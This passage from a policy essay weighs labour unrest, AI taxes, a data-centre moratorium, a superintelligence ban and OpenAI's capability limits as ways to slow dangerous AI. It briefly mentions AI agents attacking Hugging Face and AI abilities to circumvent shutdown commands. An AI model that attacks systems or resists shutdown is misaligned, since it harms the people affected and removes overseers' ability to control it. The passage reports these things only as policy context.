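| Automation at its normal pace | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 7 |
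| Faster automation, little effect on funding | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
| Faster automation, large effect on funding | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 5 |

Speeding up automation turns failure into success in the second row but not in the third. It helps only if it speeds up the ban by more than it speeds up the dangerous model. The strategy becomes less attractive the more firmly one believes that investors need savings on labour.

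In 2026, AI accidents came before any mass job losses. OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face when The Straits Times reported in September that it was still unclear how much AI would disrupt the labour market (*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, on a Reuters/Ipsos poll). On 23 September, after several AI researchers had publicly warned of extinction, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to a Chinese-language report from Hong Kong's HK01, *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026). The bill is far from an international ban, but it was proposed without mass unemployment.

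People might become angry before layoffs happen, though. Sterri and Skjelbred say that a well-founded expectation of automation could be enough, and many people already expect it. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in June that 71% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73%.

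### What movements against machines achieved

Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in any field. The most famous failed attempt to stop automation was by the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the textile industry kept mechanising.

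Some opponents of machines won long delays. In 1685 an imperial edict banned the ribbon loom in Germany, where weavers feared a machine that let one person make many ribbons at once. Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765. A delay that long would be a great success for anyone who wants time to make AI safe. But Basel allowed the loom and built a large silk-ribbon industry on it, and Cappelen and colleagues fear a similar outcome for AI. They argue that if Europe banned AI development after labour unrest, the United States and China could continue and grow faster, which would tempt other countries to follow them. They also doubt that unrest in one country would do much to change policy in another. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that workers everywhere would face the same threat. However, workers in China, for instance, can't form independent unions.

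New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, under a law that Cappelen and colleagues attribute to worries about automation. The law has kept petrol station attendants employed for decades, but it has not stopped anyone from developing better pumps, which drivers in other states use every day. A similar law for accountants would protect their jobs in one place, while AI development would continue elsewhere.

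Unions have recently bargained over how employers use new technology, not over whether anyone may develop it. Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, partly over AI. Their contract lets writers use AI with a studio's consent and forbids studios from requiring it. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck in 2024 and demanded a complete ban on automated cranes, gates and trucks. They settled for a contract that lets employers introduce some new equipment if they protect jobs. Neither contract limited what developers could build, which is unsurprising because unions bargain with employers, and AI developers employ very few of these unions' members.

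### What worried people want

In an October survey reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. This supports the idea that a movement based on job losses could be larger than one based on extinction.

But concern about control is also widespread. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many say the same of protecting workers. Campaigners may therefore not need to talk about jobs to get majority support.

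People also worry more about jobs in general than about their own. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers fear technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Even those who fear this may not act. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes a truck driver in Minnesota who expects self-driving trucks to take his job and sees nothing he can do about it. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that a sudden shock would overcome this resignation, but a shock could also deepen it.

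Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the question asked. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely, partly because they want to stay ahead of China. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico survey in which 48% favoured a pause and 31% opposed one. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. These answers are compatible if people want to keep the AI they have and avoid something much more powerful. A ban on frontier research could satisfy both wishes, although support for a pause in September is weak evidence of how many people would support a ban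 lasting decades.

CBS News found that worry about jobs was especially common among people who wanted the government to restrict AI. This fits the strategy, but a general dislike of AI could explain both opinions.

When pollsters ask specifically about job losses, workers support help and compensation. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* describes a survey of about 2,500 working-class voters for Working Families Power, an advocacy group. Of those surveyed, 84% supported free training for displaced workers, 79% wanted companies to share the gains from AI with their staff, and 69% supported taxing large companies that replace workers. All three policies would allow automation to continue. Members of Congress have responded mostly with similar proposals, including longer unemployment benefits when unemployment is high. Those benefits would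 cushion the shock of job losses just when Sterri and Skjelbred expect the movement to begin.

The midterm elections of November 2026 showed that voters can restrict the industry for reasons unrelated to jobs. They approved 40 of 41 ballot measures against data centres, including an outright ban on building them in Ohio, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026). The article was written by survey researchers, who had asked Americans in August why they opposed data centres. Of those who answered, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and 10% utility bills. Job losses were not among the reasons listed. In Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, however, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says data centres stand for voters' fear of being replaced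 as well as for rising energy prices. He may be right about some voters, but he leads a group that campaigns on AI.

A law's effect on safety depends more on what it restricts than on why people voted for it. A ban on new data centres could limit developers' compute even if voters only wanted cheaper electricity, though developers may build elsewhere. A retraining scheme for workers would not restrict AI training, even if people voted for it because they feared AI.

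## What the claim implies for taxes, moratoria and bans

In 2026 American politicians proposed restrictions on several steps in the pathway from automating labour to building a dangerous model. A tax on AI use would make AI more expensive for the firms that buy it. A moratorium on data centres would limit computing power regardless of who funds it, and a ban on superintelligence would apply to the model itself. OpenAI has also proposed limits.

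| Proposal | What it acts on | What it could interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Sales of AI, and perhaps some internal use | Firms' savings on labour and developers' revenue |
| Senator Kelly's excise taxes | AI use, profits and digital advertising | Developers' revenue and investors' returns |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act | New computing power | The step from money to larger models |
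| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capability | The building of a dangerous model |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Capability compared with people's | The building of a model far beyond human ability |

None of the bills had become law by the start of December 2026. American bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

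### A tax on tokens

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act with two colleagues on 6 August. The bill would tax developers on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The House referred it to two committees (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026), and it has apparently stayed there.

According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a service that tracks legislation, a developer would owe 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of what customers pay for its AI services, whichever is larger. The rates would be higher when unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, is above 5%. The money would fund a Work Protection Administration, which would pay for jobs in areas such as housing and childcare.

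Casar argued in The American Prospect that the tax should slow job losses as well as pay for new jobs. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, calls the price of a token essentially the wage of a machine, and points out that employers pay payroll tax on people but not on AI. (Firms can deduct AI costs from their taxable profits, but they can deduct wages too, so payroll tax is the more important difference for a firm that rents its AI.)

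The freight firm's thirty-six accountants cost $3.6 million a year, including up to about $256,000 in payroll tax at the usual employer rate of 7.65%. A 3% tax on the $800,000 AI system would be $24,000. The table shows the effect of higher rates if the developer passed the whole tax on to the firm. Its last column applies to a firm for which AI is still too expensive, and assumes that the price falls 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured.

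| Tax rate | Cost of the AI system with tax | Saving from replacing 36 accountants | How long the tax delays a switch to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $800,000 | $2.80m | – |
| 3% | $824,000 | $2.78m | 4 days |
| 32% | $1,056,000 | $2.54m | 40 days |
| 350% | $3,600,000 | $0 | 7 months |

*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) claims that the tax would help offset the tax break for automating a job. At the starting rate, it would offset less than a tenth of the difference in payroll tax. A 32% rate would offset all of it, but the freight firm would still save $2.5 million by switching. The rate would have to reach 350% to remove the firm's reason to switch, and seven months of falling prices would restore that reason.

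A tax might affect the invention of automation more than its adoption. If AI developers reacted to a 3% tax as strongly as makers of factory machinery react to a 3% fall in low-skill wages, they would invent 6% to 14% less automation. The real effect would probably be much smaller because AI models are so cheap and general.

A tax set as a percentage of the price of AI shrinks as that price falls. A fixed charge for each task, such as reconciling an account, would not shrink, but tasks are harder to count than money. A fixed charge per token would be easier to collect, but developers could avoid much of it by fitting more text into each token. In an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog, a defender of the bill said that taxing the higher of the two amounts is meant to stop developers from gaming the definition.

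The rising rate also doesn't account for workers who move to worse-paid jobs. If all thirty-six accountants did so, unemployment would not rise and the tax rate would stay at its minimum. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study effects such as lower pay and shorter hours, but the rate would not depend on its findings.

Many economists would rather tax corporate profits, because taxing something firms use in production can discourage them from using it even where it is worth its cost. The bill's defender answered that revenue from an AI tax grows when firms use more AI, whereas profits may have nothing to do with AI. This is a reasonable argument for using the tax to pay for jobs, but its starting rate is far too low to slow automation.

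### What the tax would take from developers

Even if the funding claim is entirely true, this tax would hardly delay the next training run. If it covered all of Anthropic's sales, and Anthropic paid it without raising prices, it would cost about $2 billion a year at the company's third-quarter revenue. That is 8% of the annual rate at which Anthropic spent on computing power and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. But its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and at that pace it grows by 3% in about a week.

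It might not reach a developer's own research at all. Casar's office describes the first amount as based on tokens that companies sell, which would leave out those they use themselves. PRIA describes it as based on tokens processed, which could include them. The difference matters less than it seems. Let S be the market value of the tokens a developer sells in a year and I the value of those it uses internally. If customers pay market value, the developer owes the larger of

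3% × S and 2% × (S + I)

The second amount is larger only if I is more than half of S. A developer with $68 billion in sales could use $34 billion worth of its own AI for research without owing anything extra. Beyond that point, an OpenAI researcher who runs $600 of agents a day would add $12 a day to the company's tax bill. Because every sale is taxed and most internal use isn't, the law would give developers a slight reason to move chips from customers to research. The law also exempts some research uses entirely, though that exemption may be meant for universities.

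Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need separate treatment because nobody sells their tokens. Under the bill, a company that runs such a model owes the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A freight firm that dismissed thirty-six accountants would clearly owe it, but one that ran the same model and stopped hiring could claim that it had not reduced those costs.

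Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, proposed a different mixture of taxes. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports that he introduced his bill on 24 September without co-sponsors, and no later action is known. According to CBS News, it would tax digital advertising revenue at 5% and excess profits at 50%. It would also tax AI usage, based on how much data a model generates. The money would go into a fund for workers, which would begin with $30 billion from the Treasury. Unemployment benefits would replace at least 75% of a worker's wage for 26 weeks.

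The profits tax would collect little from a company like Anthropic while it operates close to break-even, but it could affect funding much more than the token tax does, because investors are paying for future profits. On the assumptions used earlier, Anthropic needs an annual profit of $60 billion to justify a value of $1.5 trillion. Suppose the tax exempted $20 billion of that as an ordinary return and took half of the rest. Shareholders would keep $40 billion, and at the same multiple the company would be worth $1 trillion. Investors who foresaw this would provide less money for training. The tax would do little to discourage the freight firm from using existing AI, because taking half of a developer's excess profit gives it no reason to raise its prices.

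The advertising tax is the only one of the three that would apply to income unrelated to saving labour. Alphabet and Meta could pay for frontier models out of advertising even if no firm used AI to replace workers. A 5% tax would leave them with most of that income.

A bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June goes further. According to Roll Call, it would levy a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The government would own half of each company and pay dividends to taxpayers. With half the votes, the government might be able to hold back a dangerous model. But taxpayers would receive less money if the company slowed down, so the measure could make up for lost wages while weakening the public's incentive to restrain AI.

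### A moratorium on data centres

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 25 March 2026, and announced the proposal with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. The bill tracker Congress.wiki showed no further progress by late May, and there is no sign of any since.

The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) defines these as facilities that develop or run AI models at scale, or that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. Connected facilities count together, so a developer could not avoid the limit by linking several 15-megawatt sites.

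The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reports that the moratorium would end only when Congress passed a law expressly ending it. The bill sets out what that law should contain, including federal safety reviews of AI, protection for workers and a right for local communities to approve data centres. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to support safety legislation, or at least a law that resembled it. A later Congress could still end the moratorium with a weak law.

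Unlike the taxes, this proposal would restrict how developers spend their funding. Investors could still provide hundreds of billions of dollars, but developers could not use the money to build new data centres in the United States. The proposal would also slow a company that paid for training its models with advertising income or military money, whereas a tax on labour-saving AI would not.

During a three-year moratorium, developers would keep the chips they already have, and software would keep improving. If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every 9 to 16 months, the same chips would do 5 to 16 times as much work by the end. The improvement would be slower if a shortage of chips delayed researchers' experiments.

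Developers could also take chips away from customers. Scarce compute goes to whoever values it most, and OpenAI already spends several times as much on agents for each researcher as the freight firm spends to replace an accountant. A shortage would probably raise prices for the freight firm before it made OpenAI cut back on research agents. So the moratorium might protect accountants' jobs more than it slows the automation of AI research.

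A national moratorium has one advantage over a state ban such as Ohio's, because developers couldn't avoid it by building in Indiana. They could still build abroad, but the bill directs the Commerce Department to block exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. Chips made outside the United States would be harder to control.

Senator Elizabeth Warren prefers to tax data centres by the energy they use, according to Skye Jacobs' *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. Such a tax would reach internal research, since a chip uses the same electricity whether its output goes to a customer or a researcher. But electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. A $30,000 H100 chip that lasts five years costs $6,000 a year, plus perhaps $1,000 for power, so a tax that doubled the power bill would raise the total by only about a seventh.

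### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, three weeks after announcing it. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), their announcement cited the attack on Hugging Face. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If this Congress does not pass it, the bill would have to be reintroduced in 2027, when President Trump, who has resisted calls for more AI oversight, could still veto it.

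Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways, and the Act would make it illegal to develop or deploy a system that met either definition. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

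How much the law prohibits depends on the word "match". A model that could do the whole job of an accountant, a lawyer and a programmer would match people across a broad range of tasks, even if it were no cleverer than they are. The law would therefore prohibit the general-purpose AI office worker that developers want to sell, long before anyone built something smarter than every human. However, the Associated Press and Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, describe the threshold as exceeding human cognitive ability. Under that definition, a developer could build a model exactly as capable as the freight firm's staff and sell it to every office in the country.

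The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. The department would then review models before their release and monitor frontier systems for as long as they exist. It would oversee the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous abilities, such as circumventing a shutdown command. A person who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves it.

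A ban on models with dangerous capabilities is the most direct response to the capability claim. It would apply whether a model was funded by savings on labour, advertising or a government, and it would cover models that a developer used only for its own research. It would still stop dangerous models if the wage and funding claims were both false. A program that replaced many bookkeepers would remain legal if it could do only bookkeeping.

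The ban might miss some dangerous systems. An AI that was superhuman only at software and mathematics might not count as broadly capable, although it could automate much of AI research. The second definition would cover it only if officials could show that it was able to disempower humanity, and a test thorough enough to show that might itself be dangerous. A model could also reach the prohibited level without its developers noticing, since they often discover what a model can do after training it. The pause would help with this because it would stop training before anyone had to decide whether a model was prohibited.

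The ban would also apply only within the United States. The bill would commit the country to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, but other governments would have to cooperate.

### OpenAI's limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the industry limit how far AI may surpass people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if people could no longer understand it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human capabilities grew, but developers would have to show at each threshold that they had adequate safeguards. Under the proposal, the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, according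 to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

OpenAI wants to set the thresholds using perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N tokens that actually occur in a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better, so a limit on intelligence would be a perplexity that no model could go below.

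Perplexity is an attractive measure because developers can calculate it during training, before a model is put to use. But it depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the word "reconciliation" a probability of one in sixteen. A model that treats the word as a single token has a perplexity of 16. A model that splits it into two tokens has a perplexity of 4 per token, although it predicts the word no better. Developers could correct for this by measuring per character, but to compare models they would also have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data.

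According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki accepts that perplexity values from different laboratories are hard to compare and miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Missing those improvements is a serious weakness, because the faster rise in Epoch AI's index since 2024 began with reasoning models. A developer could stay above the minimum perplexity and still make its models much more capable. OpenAI has published its own progress on the measure, but outsiders cannot check the figures because they come from the company's internal code.

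The phrase "relative to people" is also unclear. If human capabilities include what people can do with AI's help, every better model would raise the limit for the next one.

Like the Sanders and Casar bill, the proposal would limit AI capability. But it would leave labour-replacing automation almost untouched, because a model that equalled the best human in every occupation, without surpassing them, would be within the limit. The freight firm could still lose its last four accountants to automation, and the leverage claim would apply in full. People might then have to rely on AI systems to check whether the limit was still being respected.

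OpenAI does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. It says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that common standards would keep careful developers from losing ground. That gives a company good reason to want a rule that binds its rivals, but also gives reason to doubt that a voluntary rule would last, since the first developer to leave would gain whatever the others had given up.

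### Restricting use or development

Sterri and Skjelbred argue against banning only the use of AI because private research would continue and cause a sudden jump when the ban failed. A milder form of this objection applies to a usage tax that exempts internal research. Both objections would be weaker if investors were impatient.

A pause on development can also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. If chip makers kept building better hardware while training was illegal, developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. The moratorium would prevent much of this build-up in the United States, and combining it with a pause on training would make more sense than either alone.

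Development is easier to police than use, because a handful of companies train frontier models, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, whereas millions of firms use AI on ordinary office computers. An inspector who visited the freight firm would find it hard to tell which accounts a person had reconciled. But a ban on training would not help the thirty-six accountants, because the model that replaced them already exists. The most dangerous models would not arrive while the ban held, but firms would go on adopting current models for years, and people would lose leverage as adoption spread.

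Anyone who believes the leverage claim therefore has a reason to want both kinds of restriction, at least in occupations such as policing, defence and the inspection of AI, whereas the capability claim alone gives no reason to restrict the freight firm.

The distinction does not hold inside a frontier developer, where using AI agents for research is part of building the next model. A government could restrict that use specifically, for example by limiting how much of its compute a developer may give to research agents, or by requiring people to approve each large experiment. Such a rule would affect customers very little. Neither the token tax nor the moratorium includes such a rule, although the department that Sanders and Casar propose could presumably write one.

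### What restriction would cost

Kelly himself says that AI could cure diseases and create new industries. If he is right, a law that delays AI would lead to more deaths from disease and lower incomes. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner weigh such gains against p(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. They compare how well off a representative person would be in scenarios ranging from extinction to great abundance. They find that even a small chance of extinction justifies large spending on AI safety, and that in some cases the person would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

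A much simpler calculation than theirs shows how this can happen. Let u(g) be the value of a year of life with g times today's consumption, and count extinction as zero. If p is the probability of extinction, developing the AI is worth the risk only if

(1 − p) × u(g) > u(1)

Suppose a year of life today is worth six times what a person consumes in it, so u(1) = 6. The answer then depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The middle column below uses u(g) = 6 + ln g, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to u. The last column uses u(g) = 7 − 1/g, in which each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

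| Consumption if all goes well | Highest acceptable risk, each doubling worth the same | Highest acceptable risk, each doubling worth half the last |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 100 times | 43% | 14% |

Under the second assumption, no amount of wealth could justify a risk above one in seven, because people who already live comfortably would gain little from a hundredfold increase in wealth compared with what they would lose by dying.

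These figures apply to a choice between having AI now and never having it. A moratorium only postpones AI, so its value depends on how much safer each year of delay would make AI. On the second assumption, with a tenfold rise in consumption at stake, a person loses 0.9 on this scale for each year of delay. A person with fifty years left to live would lose 6.9 for each of those years through extinction, or 345 in total. Delay is then worthwhile if each year of it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. On the first assumption, the threshold is a little over half a percentage point.

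If a delay also holds back medical progress, it has to reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile. About 0.7% of the world's people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many people now alive as would die because of it. That assumption is extreme, and anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a much smaller reduction. But the calculation shows that a pause could lead to many deaths if nobody learned to make AI safer during it.

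A pause might reduce ordinary growth only slightly. In Jones and Tonetti's main forecast, the acceleration from automation adds only 4% to output by 2040. A ban on more powerful models would also let firms keep using the ones they have. Economists who expect bottlenecks to hold AI back for decades should therefore expect a pause to sacrifice little output, although many of them would also think it unnecessary.

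Opponents of regulation often point to China. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican from Indiana, warning against "falling behind China". She was speaking about fifty different state laws, but the argument applies more strongly to a ban. If Chinese developers were nine months behind and kept their pace, a permanent American ban would delay the first dangerous model by nine months, and a less friendly government might control it. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers depended on American chips or learned from American models, and export controls could extend it further. A unilateral ban is most useful as an offer to other countries, since the United States can hardly ask them to stop while its own developers continue.

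Evasion would also get easier with time. Mechanize's founders think a sufficiently useful technology always escapes control, and software progress gives their view some support. At the rate of improvement assumed above for the moratorium, the compute needed to train a given model will fall at least 180-fold in ten years. A training run that now needs a huge data centre might then fit in a building inspectors would not notice. A ban on large training runs would slow that progress somewhat, because researchers need large experiments to find some improvements, but could test many others on a few hundred chips. A government that wanted a permanent ban would eventually have to keep lowering its compute threshold, or restrict research on algorithms, which would intrude much further into universities and private life than closing a few dozen data centres.
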